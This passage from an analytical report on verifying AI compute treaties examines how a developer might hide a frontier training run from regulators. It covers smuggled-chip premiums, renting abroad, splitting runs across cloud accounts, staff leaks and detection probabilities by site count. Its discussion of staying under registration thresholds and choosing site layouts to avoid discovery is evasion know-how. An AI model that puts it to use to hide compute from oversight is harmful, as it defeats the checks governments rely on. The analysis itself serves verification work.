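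The critic replies that chips mostly break after about five years of use, so a decade-long project that cannot buy new ones would run out of hardware. If that lifetime is right, a long research programme would cost much more than the purchase price of its first chips. It would hardly affect a developer who wants one model in two years.

Scher and colleagues' treaty draft resembles the critic's world more than Plan A does, because it keeps lawful training small. Under the treaty, a hidden developer would not have to keep pace with an industry with 200 times its computing power.

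## The price of chips and cloud capacity outside reporting channels

Rahman's hardware estimates assume normal prices. Under a chip register, an evader would have to buy unregistered chips at a premium. No such register exists yet, so the best evidence of the premium comes from American export controls. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and Chinese companies have kept buying them from smugglers.

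### What smuggled chips cost

In 2024 and 2025, documented premiums ranged from about 30% to 100%. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) lists one order of about 2,000 chips that sold for $103 million, when the manufacturer would have charged $50 million. Another order, of 4,800 chips, sold for $230 million rather than the manufacturer's $180 million.

The 2026 figures are much higher. The most complete price series is for a server with eight B300s, which are among Nvidia's most advanced chips. The first two prices in the table come from The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*, a Reuters report from April 2026. The June price comes from Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, which cites the Financial Times. The autumn prices come from *倒卖B300* (2026), an article in the Chinese business magazine Caijing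 (财经杂志). The last price comes from Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026), which relays the South China Morning Post.

| Date | Price in China (yuan) | Multiple of the US price |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4 million | 1.1 |
| April 2026 | 7 million | 1.8 |
| June 2026 | over 8 million | 2.1 |
| September 2026 | over 15 million | 3.9 |
| 10 October 2026 | over 17 million | 4.4 |
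| Early December 2026 | 22 million | 5.7 |

The multiples assume seven yuan to the dollar and an American price of $500,000 in late 2025 and $550,000 afterwards. Sources disagree about the American price. The South China Morning Post found listings of $770,000 to $1.2 million, which would lower the last multiple to between 2.6 and 4.1. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that the Washington Post compared quotes of $3 million to $3.4 million in Shenzhen with $500,000 to $600,000 in the United States.

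Most of these are asking prices, and many of the offers are not real. 财经杂志 followed a broker who looked for B300 servers for two months without completing a sale. He once joined 40 or 50 people outside a Shenzhen hotel where an owner of servers was supposedly staying, and everyone he asked turned out to be another middleman. According to The Insider's *WP*, dealers show the goods only to buyers who pay in advance. Actual sale prices may therefore be lower than those in the table, but some buyers lose deposits to fraud.

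The B300 may also be the wrong chip to consider, because Rahman's evader uses H100s, GH200s and A100s. Older chips can cost far less even after a steep price rise. The price of an A100 server in China rose from about 200,000 yuan in late 2025 to as much as 600,000 yuan (about $86,000) in June 2026. Rahman's figures imply roughly $92,000 for an eight-chip A100 server. If the Chinese servers also hold eight chips, an evader could have paid the tripled price and stayed within Rahman's budget.

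### Why the premium rose

Smuggled chips were once so plentiful that renting one in China cost less than in the United States, but enforcement then tightened. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro, a server maker, over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to send Nvidia servers to Chinese buyers. Taiwan and Malaysia also opened investigations. Traders told Reuters that the crackdown had dried up supply. In November, after a new American rule, Nvidia asked its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to four Southeast Asian countries. One trader quoted in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China* expected existing stock to run out within two or three months.

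Enforcement doesn't explain the whole price increase, since the price nearly doubled between June and September, before the November rule. Demand was also growing quickly. Three large Chinese AI developers reported that use of their models had risen as much as six- or sevenfold between December and March.

Buyers also pay less for smuggled chips when they have a legal alternative. In April 2025 the United States restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Over the next three months, dealers in China sold more than $1 billion of banned chips. Epoch AI notes that demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall when the United States lifted the restriction in July.

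US permission to sell chips to China does not guarantee sales. Washington agreed to allow sales of the more powerful H200 in return for 25% of the revenue (China Money Network, *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips*, 2026). Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* reports that the US government approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Yet Chinese customs officers had orders to stop H200s at the border. Months after the approval, the American commerce secretary confirmed that Nvidia had not sold any H200s to Chinese companies, while smuggled B300s kept rising in price.

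Nvidia refuses to service or repair smuggled machines, which should make them worth less to a buyer. It also means the purchase price understates the cost of keeping them running. A buyer who orders one spare server for every ten pays 10% more for the same working capacity.

### Adding the premium to the concealment ratio

If every chip in the hidden run carries the premium and the open run pays the normal price, the calculation is simple:

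concealment ratio with premium = concealment ratio × (1 + premium)

A 50% premium raises a ratio of 3 to 4.5. The hardware for Rahman's 34-site run then costs $46.5 million instead of $31 million. Rent and wages carry no such premium, so with $7 million for premises and staff, the total cost rises by 41%, from $38 million to $53.5 million.

At the December 2026 multiple of 5.7, the ratio would be 17 and the hardware would cost about $177 million. Many companies could not afford that, though most governments could. The two-site run that breaks the treaty draft's ban would still cost only about $9 million, so even the highest recorded premium would do little to deter violations of a threshold as low as 10^24 FLOP.

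Chips cost more outside reporting channels only where someone restricts or counts them. A developer hiding a training run from the European or Californian authorities can buy its hardware openly at the normal price.

### How many chips got through

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's.

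Indictments and press investigations describe about 157,000 chips, equal to 282,000 H100s, that allegedly left the legal supply chain and went to China or disappeared on the way. In one calculation, Epoch AI reduces this figure to account for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then raises it to include undiscovered cases. The resulting median estimate is 530,000.

The other calculation starts from dealers in China. Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 of them in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year, with a higher upper limit during the H20 ban. It then adds chips that companies imported without a dealer, for a median of 700,000 chips.

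Epoch AI averages the simulated results of the two methods, giving more weight to the first. Averaging narrows the interval, but some of the same sales appear in the data for both, so the real uncertainty is probably wider than the published range.

Other estimates are similar. The American think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, and Epoch AI's figure for that year is 169,000. These estimates are not fully independent, because Epoch AI modelled its dealer calculation on the CNAS one. Trade statistics are a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the gap would correspond to about 180,000 H100-equivalents through Malaysia alone.

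An evader with 34 sites would be a small buyer in a market of this size. Its 544 chips are less than 0.1% of Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips smuggled into China, and one dealer told the New York Times in 2024 that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. Rahman's largest run uses 75,000 H100s, or 11% of that estimate, so an evader attempting it would be one of the biggest buyers and would push up the price.

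### How much came to light, and when

Epoch AI had to assume a discovery rate to estimate smuggling, so its estimates are not evidence of how often smugglers get caught. It drew on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud for its median rate of 25%, and its range is 10% to 80% (a footnote gives the upper end as 60%).

The known cases suggest that larger diversions are more likely to be noticed. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for about 90% of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, denies wrongdoing. One order of 2,400 chips was large enough to trigger an on-site inspection by Nvidia. Small sales rarely appear in the list, which could mean that they are uncommon or that nobody notices them.

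Discovery was also slow. In March 2026, prosecutors brought charges over $510 million worth of Supermicro servers that they say reached China in April and May 2025. In December 2026, the New York Times found nearly 400 servers with restricted chips by reading Chinese corporate filings. *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang*, by Zhao, Wee and colleagues, reports that many of those filings were at least a year old. If discovery takes about a year, an evader would have time to finish a six-month run, but a two-year run could be interrupted halfway through. Epoch AI adds that catching a repeat offender exposes earlier deals, so an evader can still be exposed through its supplier long after delivery.

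### Prices under a global register

Chinese law does not forbid the sale of these chips. The legal risk falls mainly on the people who divert them from lawful supply in other countries, while dealers in Shenzhen can advertise on social media. The Chinese price therefore reflects only part of the risk that the draft treaty's global register would create, since a seller anywhere would have to explain a missing chip.

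Export controls also leave most of the world open to buyers. *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that thousands of used B300s went on sale outside China after the November rule. The rule made the chips scarcer in Shenzhen but easier to buy elsewhere. A global register, by contrast, would leave an evader no unregulated country to buy in.

A rough formula shows how the seller's risk enters the price:

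lowest acceptable price per chip = open-market price + (q × F ÷ n)

To cover the risk of punishment, a seller would need an extra qF/n per chip, where q is the chance of getting caught, F is what the seller would pay to avoid the punishment, and n is the number of chips sold. As an invented example, suppose an installed H100 costs $50,000, q is 25% and F is $5 million. A seller of 32 chips would need another $39,000 per chip, a premium of 78%. A seller of 544 chips would need only $2,300 more per chip, although a sale of that size is probably easier to discover. Rewards for informers would raise both q and the price. The example suggests that small secret purchases could carry the highest premiums.

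Some factors would lower the price. A treaty might leave only a handful of secret buyers, whereas an entire industry now bids for smuggled chips in China. Owners who missed the registration deadline could not sell their chips lawfully and might sell them cheaply. A late buyer would probably still pay more than Chinese companies do now, because a large penalty for every seller would raise the price more than having fewer buyers would lower it. But an evader who stocked up before the register opened would pay no premium, and neither would a state that held back some of its own production. To catch either of them, the verifier has to rely on an accurate first count.

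### Renting through a company abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that wanted banned chips could rent them in another country, apparently legally. An American rule from October 2023 prohibited exports to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China but did not specify whether this covered rented computing, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American export-control agency, had earlier advised that selling computing capacity was not an export.

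Renting was also cheap. In late 2026 a B300 rented for $7.19 an hour in the United States. If one B300 is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, training with 10^25 FLOP over two years would cost roughly $10 million, the same as buying the chips for one open data centre. An evader who can rent from a provider that does not ask questions does not need scattered sites and has a concealment ratio close to 1.

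Even inside China, renting was cheaper than buying. Leases on a B300 server reached 190,000 yuan a month in April 2026, or about 4.6 million over two years, while buying one cost 7 million.

Rental contracts often do not reveal who uses the chips. Reuters examined 110 internal contract approvals from Megaspeed, covering deals worth $13.3 billion, including some with a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba. According to Mint's *Inside Megaspeed's $13.3 billion AI deals*, the documents do not identify the final users or establish that anyone broke the law. Outlook India's *How Nvidia Chips Reach Firms With Chinese Ownership Despite US Curbs* reports that a Californian company with a Chinese parent agreed to lease 300 B300 servers to a Taiwanese firm known mainly for importing whisky. The American government has not accused the Californian company of wrongdoing.

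### The customer-identity rule of November 2026

BIS (2026) said its new rule was meant to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions by using data centres in third countries. The rule took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre that the supplier knows will give more than a set amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China or another listed country. It also covers companies whose parent is headquartered in one of those countries. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the limit equals about 750 H100s. It applies to the combined capacity of data centres that share work over a network.

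Chip suppliers must keep records of how the data centres they supply check their customers, including who owns those customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that a data centre's failure to provide enough information is a warning sign that the supplier must resolve before shipping the chips.

The rule's future is uncertain. It is an interim rule, open to comment until 19 January 2027, and it gives data centres that already serve such customers 90 days from its start to obtain a licence (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether the agency has the authority to regulate a service. BIS had asked Congress for a law to cover remote access, but Congress has not passed it.

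The rule leaves a large gap for hidden training because it limits how much capacity a customer can use at once, but not the total over time. At Rahman's rate of use, 750 H100s would perform about 3.8 × 10^25 operations in two years, as many as Meta used to train Llama 3.1. The rule also screens customers by nationality, not by what they train, so an American or European developer hiding a run from its own regulator would pass.

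### Splitting a run between cloud accounts

A regulator could instead ask cloud providers to look for training itself. The obvious way to evade this is compute structuring, which means splitting a training run into parts and spreading them over several accounts or providers. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, argue that providers could probably detect this. They consider evaders who run the parts one after another, who run them side by side and exchange updates, or who make training look like other work.

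Their argument rests on five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud providers can host the training of a frontier model.
- Providers can record the hardware, running time, network traffic and energy use of each job without reading the customer's code or data.
- They know who their customers are.
- They share information about large jobs with each other or with a central regulator.
- The developer wants to finish within about 18 months.

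According to Seferis and Fist, providers already collect most of the technical data, but arrangements for sharing it are only partly in place, and completing them would require governments to agree.

The proposed check has two stages. First, a provider estimates each job's total operations, its speed and the bandwidth between its machines, and treats the job as possible training if any of these exceeds a set limit. Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10^24 operations, far below the legal threshold of 10^26, to catch the parts of a larger run. The second stage adds up the operations in a customer's suspicious jobs, including those that run in sequence and those that exchange large amounts of data. If the total passes the legal threshold, or the combined speed is high enough to train a frontier model within three or four years, an inspector examines the jobs more closely.

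An evader who splits a training run across accounts gains nothing by running the parts in sequence, because the total stays the same, while running them in parallel creates traffic between the accounts. Seferis and Fist argue that even a thousandfold reduction in communication would leave enough traffic to notice, and that only training with almost no data exchange would defeat the check.

Newer methods come closer to that limit. Combining infrequent synchronization with compression cuts the traffic of Rahman's 34-site run nearly 3,000-fold, but each site would still send about half a terabyte a day. That is suspicious if the provider has recognised the job as training, but less so otherwise. The evidence that providers can recognise training is fairly encouraging. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports identifying training from basic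 hardware readings with 98.2% accuracy overall, though only 43% to 87% on the hardest disguised cases.

The assumptions about customers and providers are weaker. Adding up a customer's jobs works only if the provider knows which accounts belong to that customer, and the Megaspeed documents show that a contract may reveal little about this. The small number of frontier providers helps oversight only when each part of the run is very large. Seferis and Fist make this point about frontier models, where it holds, but almost any cloud company could host a 16-chip share of the 34-site run.

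The time limit also depends on which rule the check is meant to enforce. Seferis and Fist consider a delay of three years or more effectively safe because the state of the art will have moved on by then. That reasoning is much weaker under a treaty that slows the whole industry.

A low legal limit would also produce more false alarms. If the limit were the treaty draft's 10^24 FLOP, the same hundredfold margin would make providers flag every job above 10^22 FLOP, which 16 H100s exceed in about a week. Seferis and Fist accept false alarms because only a few companies can afford frontier training. At 10^22 FLOP, providers would have to check far more customers, most of whom would be doing nothing forbidden.

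## Staff, repairs and contracts as points of exposure

An evader that owns its chips avoids a cloud provider's checks but has to house them. Each of the 34 sites in Rahman's 10^25 FLOP run needs premises, electricity and an internet connection, which makes about a hundred contracts in total. The 4,706-site run needs about 14,000. Sixteen chips draw roughly 16 kilowatts day and night, as much as 13 households, so a landlord or electricity company has some reason to ask what the room is for. Somebody also has to deliver the servers, install them and return to repair them when they break.

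Some of this exposure occurs once per site, when the developer buys the chips, signs the lease, and has the machines delivered and installed. The rest lasts as long as the training run and includes the electricity bills, the data traffic, the repair visits and the people who know about the run. One-time events can also expose the developer long afterwards, because an invoice or an installer's memory can last for years.

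Finishing sooner doesn't necessarily reduce either the one-time exposure from leases and deliveries or the continuing exposure from running sites. Shortening the 34-site run to six months requires about 625 sites, and so 18 times as many leases and deliveries. The continuing exposure also rises, from about 25,000 site-days to 116,000, because the number of sites grows much faster than the run shortens.

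### Repairs

Meta reported 419 hardware failures in 54 days of training Llama 3.1 on 16,384 chips, or about one per 50,000 chip-hours. Rahman cites this rate in arguing that failures would not stop a dispersed run. Failures are a greater threat to the run's secrecy than to its completion. The table shows how many failures Rahman's runs would have at Meta's rate.

| Sites | Chips | Failures per day | Failures in 740 days |
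|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 0.02 | 11 |
| 34 | 544 | 0.3 | 190 |
| 101 | 1,616 | 0.8 | 570 |
| 625 | 31,250 | 15 | 11,000 |
| 4,706 | 75,296 | 36 | 26,000 |

In one data centre, an on-site crew can deal with 36 failures a day without anyone outside noticing. Spread across 4,706 sites, the same failures could require 36 trips a day to different addresses. A 16-chip site would need a visit about every 132 days, or five or six times during the run.

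The true number of visits could be higher or lower. A remote restart fixes some faults, and the chips in the largest run are idle most of the time, so they probably fail less often. But Meta's chips ran in a purpose-built data centre, whereas an improvised server room is likely to have worse cooling, and its air conditioning and routers will break too.

An evader could avoid repair visits by abandoning whatever fails. At Meta's failure rate, about 30% of the chips would fail at least once in 740 days. If every failed chip stayed out of service while the rest of its site kept working, the evader would lose about 16% of its computing over the run. Making up for that would take 19% more hardware, or about $6 million for the 34-site run, which is a low price for avoiding 190 visits.

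But in Rahman's runs a site can't keep training after a chip fails, because the replica fills nearly all of the site's memory. The evader can't keep a spare at the site either, since a seventeenth chip would put it over the treaty draft's registration threshold. The first failure would therefore stop the site. To compensate, the evader would have to start with about 190 sites instead of 34, and the hardware would cost over $170 million. The evader would be worse off setting up more than 150 extra sites to avoid 190 repair visits.

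Training a model with 110 billion parameters instead of 160 billion would reduce the need for repair visits, because the smaller model would fit on 11 of a site's 16 chips, roughly the number still working at the end. However, it would be more overtrained. Leaving broken sites idle until a scheduled visit would help less. With a visit every six months, each site would get about four visits instead of five or six, but would stand idle almost half the time.

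### How long a group can keep a secret

Rahman argues that a small team in one secure building could run an ordinary data centre, whereas a dispersed run needs people to buy, install and maintain equipment at every site, and any of them could report it. MIRI makes the point more strongly, saying that a hidden network would need "tens of thousands of nodes" and that nobody could guarantee every technician's silence. That is more sites than Rahman's largest run uses, and hundreds of times more than a run at the European threshold needs.

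A model by Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, gives a rough idea of how much the number of people matters. Grimes wanted to test whether secrets such as a faked moon landing could have lasted. The chance that a secret has come out after t years is

L = 1 − e^(−φ × t), with φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

where N is the number of people who know and p is the chance that any one of them gives the secret away in a given year, deliberately or by accident. φ stands for the expected number of leaks per year.

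Grimes estimated p from three American scandals that insiders exposed:

- The National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme lasted six years with up to 30,000 people involved.
- In the Tuskegee study, health officials withheld penicillin from black men with syphilis for 25 years. Grimes counts up to 6,700 people.
- The FBI used unsound forensic tests for six years after an employee began warning about them, with up to 500 people involved.

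Grimes assumed that by the time each secret came out, the chance of exposure had reached at least 50%, and solved the formula for p. The first two cases give about four leaks per million people per year, and the FBI case gives 245.

Rahman does not estimate how many people a hidden run would need. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 people manage the training and two more at each site know what the machines are for.

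| Sites | People who know | Chance of a leak in 740 days, lowest rate | Chance of a leak in 740 days, highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24 | 0.02% | 1% |
| 34 | 88 | 0.07% | 4% |
| 101 | 222 | 0.2% | 10% |
| 625 | 1,270 | 1% | 42% |
| 4,706 | 9,432 | 7% | 84% |

On these figures, leaks are a small risk for a run at the treaty draft's limit or the European threshold. They become a serious risk only if the run uses hundreds of sites and the higher rate applies.

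The sixtyfold gap between the two rates comes mostly from the headcounts, which are guesses. The figure of 30,000 is the agency's entire staff, most of whom probably knew nothing about PRISM. If 3,000 knew, the estimate of p would be ten times higher. Grimes deliberately chose large headcounts so that the estimates would favor the conspirators.

Grimes acknowledges a bias in the other direction, because all three secrets came out. Secrets that never came out would lower the average, but they can't be in the sample. Grimes thinks the generous headcounts more than make up for this. That may be true of the two low estimates, but it is harder to be confident about the FBI figure, which is based on a much smaller group.

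The formula also gives odd results for large groups. It caps φ at one leak a year, so even a million people would have a 13% chance of keeping a secret for 740 days. If people leak independently, the expected number of leaks should be about N × p per year. Using that rate raises the highest figure in the table from 84% to 99% and barely changes the result for the 34-site run.

The number of people who know the secret would also grow during a real run, because technicians who leave still know it and their replacements learn it. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, revised the formula for groups that change in size. The correction does not affect the table, which assumes a constant group, but the table's figures are slightly too low for an operation with much staff turnover.

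A leak ends a secret only if somebody acts on it. The FBI employee wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors, who ignored them. People raised ethical questions about the Tuskegee study in the mid-1960s, but it did not become a public scandal until 1972. None of the three secrets came out within 740 days. To stop a run before it finishes, a verifier needs people to speak up early and somewhere for them to take the information.

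### Rewards for informers

The U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information and protects them from retaliation. According to Rahman, the programme has recovered billions of dollars. The U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* would set up a similar programme, with the same percentages, for violations of export controls. Foreigners could claim rewards, and whistleblowers could report anonymously, although the government could require a name before paying. An employer who punished a whistleblower would have to reinstate the person and pay double the lost wages. Officials would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible.

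Compliance staff and internal auditors may be the first to notice strange purchases, but they would have to meet an extra condition to claim a reward. In general, they would need to have reported the matter inside the company at least 120 days earlier, or to have had reason to believe that the company was obstructing an investigation or that serious financial harm was likely. Even with both delays, a tip halfway through a two-year run would leave the authorities several months to act.

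The whistleblower bill was not yet law in early December 2026. The Senate passed it on 20 May, according to Ripon Advance's *Senate passes Rounds’ bill to crack down on smuggling of U.S. chips*. Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025), a tracker entry for the House version, lists committee approval in April 2026 as the last action. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported in December that congressional leaders had agreed to include three chip bills in the annual defence package. The whistleblower bill is not one of them.

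Even if it passes, it will cover only illegal exports. An American company that bought its chips lawfully and hid a training run at home would not have broken export rules, so its employees would have nothing to claim. Rahman proposes a parallel programme for unauthorised training.

Such a programme would need large fines to work. California's SB 53 sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation, so a 30% reward would be at most $300,000 per violation. That might not tempt an engineer who expects never to work in the industry again. If the fine equalled the $31 million of hardware in the 34-site run, the reward would be between $3 million and $9 million, provided the government could collect the fine, but an evader who had spent everything on chips might have few other assets to seize.

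Nobody knows how much rewards would change the leak rate. If they made each person ten times as likely to talk, the chance of a leak from the 34-site run would rise from 4% to about 33% at Grimes's highest rate, and from 0.07% to 0.7% at the lowest. Rewards cost honest developers almost nothing and need no new hardware, so offering them seems worthwhile even if the effect is much smaller than that.

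### Following the money

Investigators can also look for a hidden run by examining hardware purchases. Rahman compares this to catching people who split bank deposits. A series of deposits just below the reporting limit is suspicious in itself, and a bank can see all the deposits in one customer's account. Similarly, dozens of purchases each just under 16 H100-equivalents would be a reason to investigate the buyer.

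No institution sees all of a developer's chip purchases the way a bank sees an account, so the comparison with banking only partly holds. The evader can buy from several sellers, and a pattern appears only if someone combines their records. A register of every chip sale would do this, but a rule that covers only groups of more than 16 chips would miss the relevant purchases because it exempts smaller ones.

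Larger spending is also harder to hide. Rahman considers spending of $441 million or more by a private company in a market economy easy to detect, which seems right because auditors, lenders and investors would all want to know where the money had gone. The two-site run costs $1.6 million and needs four ordinary eight-chip servers, which many universities and companies buy without attracting notice. The 34-site run costs $31 million, which would be conspicuous in a start-up's accounts but could pass as routine equipment spending at a large technology company.

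### Companies and states

Rahman rates six countermeasures by how well they would work against companies and other non-state evaders, and against states.

| Countermeasure | Against non-state evaders | Against states | Burden on others | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth caps | high | low | extreme | no |
| Internet traffic monitoring | very low | very low | medium | no |
| Chip register with location checks | high | medium | low | yes |
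| Whistleblower programmes | high | low | very low | yes |
| 1,280 GB memory limit | medium | medium | low | yes |
| Challenge inspections (on-site, at short notice) | medium | medium | low | yes |

These ratings are one researcher's judgements, not measurements, and they do not distinguish between small and large runs. A "high" rating for whistleblower programmes seems too generous when the evader has two sites and a couple of dozen staff. Traffic monitoring gets the lowest rating because most internet traffic is encrypted and household connections are enough for the sites.

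The location checks in the third measure would time a chip's response to a cryptographic challenge from a server at a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be. If a large group of chips stopped responding, that would also be a warning. Rahman cautions that many chips already in use cannot be adapted for this, so an evader could rely on old hardware for years. The United States may soon require something similar for new exports. Eastland reports that one of the three bills in the defence package, the Chip Security Act, would make exporters fit advanced chips with location tracking or inventory monitoring.

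None of the six measures rates above medium against a state. A company that hides a training run depends on outsiders, including a landlord, a power utility, a bank with reporting duties, and employees who can resign and call a regulator. A government can put the machines on military land, supply them from its own grid and pay for them from a secret budget. Many of the contracts that would expose a company then never exist, or are kept in files that outside auditors may not open.

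Governments also have more power over their staff than companies do. An employee who reports a company has legal protection, at least in principle, but one who reports a secret state project to a foreign verifier may be prosecuted for espionage, as may anyone who helps. Rahman accepts that one country's whistleblower programme cannot easily reach insiders in another country's project. Rewards funded by fines would not work either, because no regulator can count on collecting a fine from a foreign government. A treaty would have to pay informers from its own fund and offer them somewhere safe to live.

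State secrecy has limits. All three of Grimes's cases involved American government bodies, one of them an intelligence agency, and their secrets came out after at least six years. The United States has independent newspapers and courts, so a government that controls its press could probably keep its secrets better. Against such a government, a verifier would have to depend more on its own spies and satellites.

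## How the chance of detection grows with sites and time

Besides hearing from an insider, a verifier might discover a hidden run by noticing a pattern of chip purchases, a steady electricity load in a building that wouldn't normally have one, or a tenant whose story makes no sense. Most of these clues lead to a single site, so a developer with more sites gives the verifier more chances to find one.

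### Many sites with a small risk each

Suppose the verifier has the same chance, p, of finding any one site before the run ends, and that finding one site doesn't affect the chance of finding another. The verifier misses one site with probability 1 − p and misses all n sites with probability (1 − p)^n. The detection probability is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The table gives P for the site counts in Rahman's runs.

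| Sites | p = 0.01% | p = 0.1% | p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% |
| 34 | 0.3% | 3% | 29% |
| 101 | 1% | 10% | 64% |
| 625 | 6% | 46% | 99.8% |
| 4,706 | 38% | 99% | nearly 100% |

The chance of detection passes one half at 69 sites if p is 1%, and at 693 sites if p is 0.1%. The two-site run that breaks the treaty draft's ban is hard to find at either value of p. The verifier would need a p of 29% for an even chance of detecting it.

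Nobody seems to have published a measured value of p for small AI sites. Koopmanschap and Barten come closest, but they only judge whether each detection method works at a given size. Utility records can expose a data centre because its load is flat day and night. However, 100 kilowatts is a normal load for millions of mid-size commercial customers, and a 16-chip site draws about a sixth of that. Aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites but still see only the outside of a building, and a state can bar them from its airspace. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden capacity is the first part of an agreement to become unworkable as sites shrink.

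A government could try to measure p by setting up test sites and asking its own investigators to find them. It would need many test sites. With 34 sites and a true p of 1%, the investigators would find nothing 71% of the time, so the government could not tell 1% from 0.1%.

Baker and colleagues are more optimistic about verification in general. They describe six largely independent layers of it, from security features in chips to whistleblowers and national intelligence, and argue that any one of them could verify compliance on its own if fully built. The detection chances of independent layers combine by the same formula as those of sites, so six layers with a 10% chance each would together have a 47% chance of detecting a violation.

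But Baker and colleagues have in mind operations with thousands of chips running for months, while the 34-site run has 544 chips. Network taps and power sensors also can only be attached to known chips, so the search for undeclared sites relies mainly on people and intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues rate the effectiveness of whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence work as "unclear".

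### When sites are not independent

The independence assumption fails when sites share suppliers and staff. If all 34 sites bought their chips from one dealer, and only the dealer's records could expose them, P would be the chance that investigators catch the dealer, however many sites there are. The formula can therefore overstate the danger of adding sites when they share suppliers.

Not knowing p has a similar effect. Suppose the verifier's methods are equally likely to be poor (p = 0.1%) or good (p = 1.9%), which averages out at 1%. The chance of finding the 34-site run falls only from 29% to 26%, but for 625 sites it falls from 99.8% to 73%, because poor methods may miss every site. The table's near-certain figures are therefore less reliable than its smaller ones.

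The formula also counts the discovery of one site as discovery of the whole run. Rahman argues that inspecting a single site can yield evidence that exposes the whole operation, but concedes that a regulator might be unable to prove that the site is part of a larger operation. MIRI concedes this too, because the owner could deny doing anything prohibited. Under the treaty draft, that denial would be fairly strong, because a room with 16 H100s is legal and needs no registration. The inspector has to show that the machines work with others elsewhere.

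If a detected site leads the verifier to the rest of the run with probability s, p × s replaces p in the formula. With p at 1% and s at one half, the chance of detecting the 34-site run falls to 16%. With s at one fifth, it falls to 7%. Shared staff and suppliers raise s, since a technician who looks after ten sites can identify all of them to the verifier.

The proposed memory limit of 1,280 GB would also help here. Rahman's 34 sites hold 2,304 GB each, so each would break the registration rule by itself, and the owner could no longer claim that the room was legal.

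### One larger hidden site

Given these figures, it is unclear why a developer would split the run at all. A two-year training run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 200 H100s at a single site, and one of 10^26 FLOP takes about 2,000. Satellite images have proved reliable for detecting sites that draw more than 10 megawatts, but a building with 2,000 H100s draws only around 2 megawatts.

If p is 1% for a small site, the 34-site run has a 29% chance of detection. A single unregistered room with 200 chips is safer unless the verifier has a better than 29% chance of finding it. With 4,706 sites and a p of 0.1%, a single building is safer unless the verifier has a better than 99% chance of finding it, and the single building also needs far fewer chips.

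Splitting chips across sites gives the developer deniability. An inspector who finds 200 unregistered chips at one site has found a violation, but the developer has to explain 16 chips only if someone connects them to the others. Rahman's threat model therefore describes a developer who breaks the ban on training but stays below the registration threshold at every site. A developer willing to break both rules would do better with one or a few mid-sized buildings, so verifiers should search for those at least as hard as for scattered rooms.

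### Adding time

The first formula says nothing about how long the run lasts. A second one, which is only an illustration, separates three kinds of exposure:

P = 1 − exp(−(a × n + b × n × T + c × T))

Here n is the number of sites and T the length of the run in years. The other letters are rates at which the verifier makes discoveries:

- a is the expected number of discoveries per site from one-time events, such as buying and delivering the chips.
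- b is the expected number per site per year from running it, through electricity use and repair visits, for example.
- c is the expected number per year from the core team, which exists however many sites there are.

The terms in the bracket add up to the expected number of discoveries over the whole run. If discoveries happen independently and at random, the chance of none is e raised to the negative of that number.

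Now fix the total number of site-years, W = n × T, so that a run of half the length needs twice the sites. The bracket becomes

a × W ÷ T + b × W + c × T

Slowing down leaves the middle term unchanged. It lowers the one-time term, because there are fewer sites to set up, and raises the core-team term, because the team has to keep its secret for longer. The sum is lowest when the one-time and core-team terms are equal, at

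T = √(a × W ÷ c)

This example uses 68 site-years (34 sites for two years) and the invented values a = 0.003, b = 0.002 and c = 0.05.

| Length of run | Sites | One-time term | Running term | Core-team term | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 136 | 0.408 | 0.136 | 0.025 | 43% |
| 1 year | 68 | 0.204 | 0.136 | 0.050 | 32% |
| 2 years | 34 | 0.102 | 0.136 | 0.100 | 29% |
| 4 years | 17 | 0.051 | 0.136 | 0.200 | 32% |

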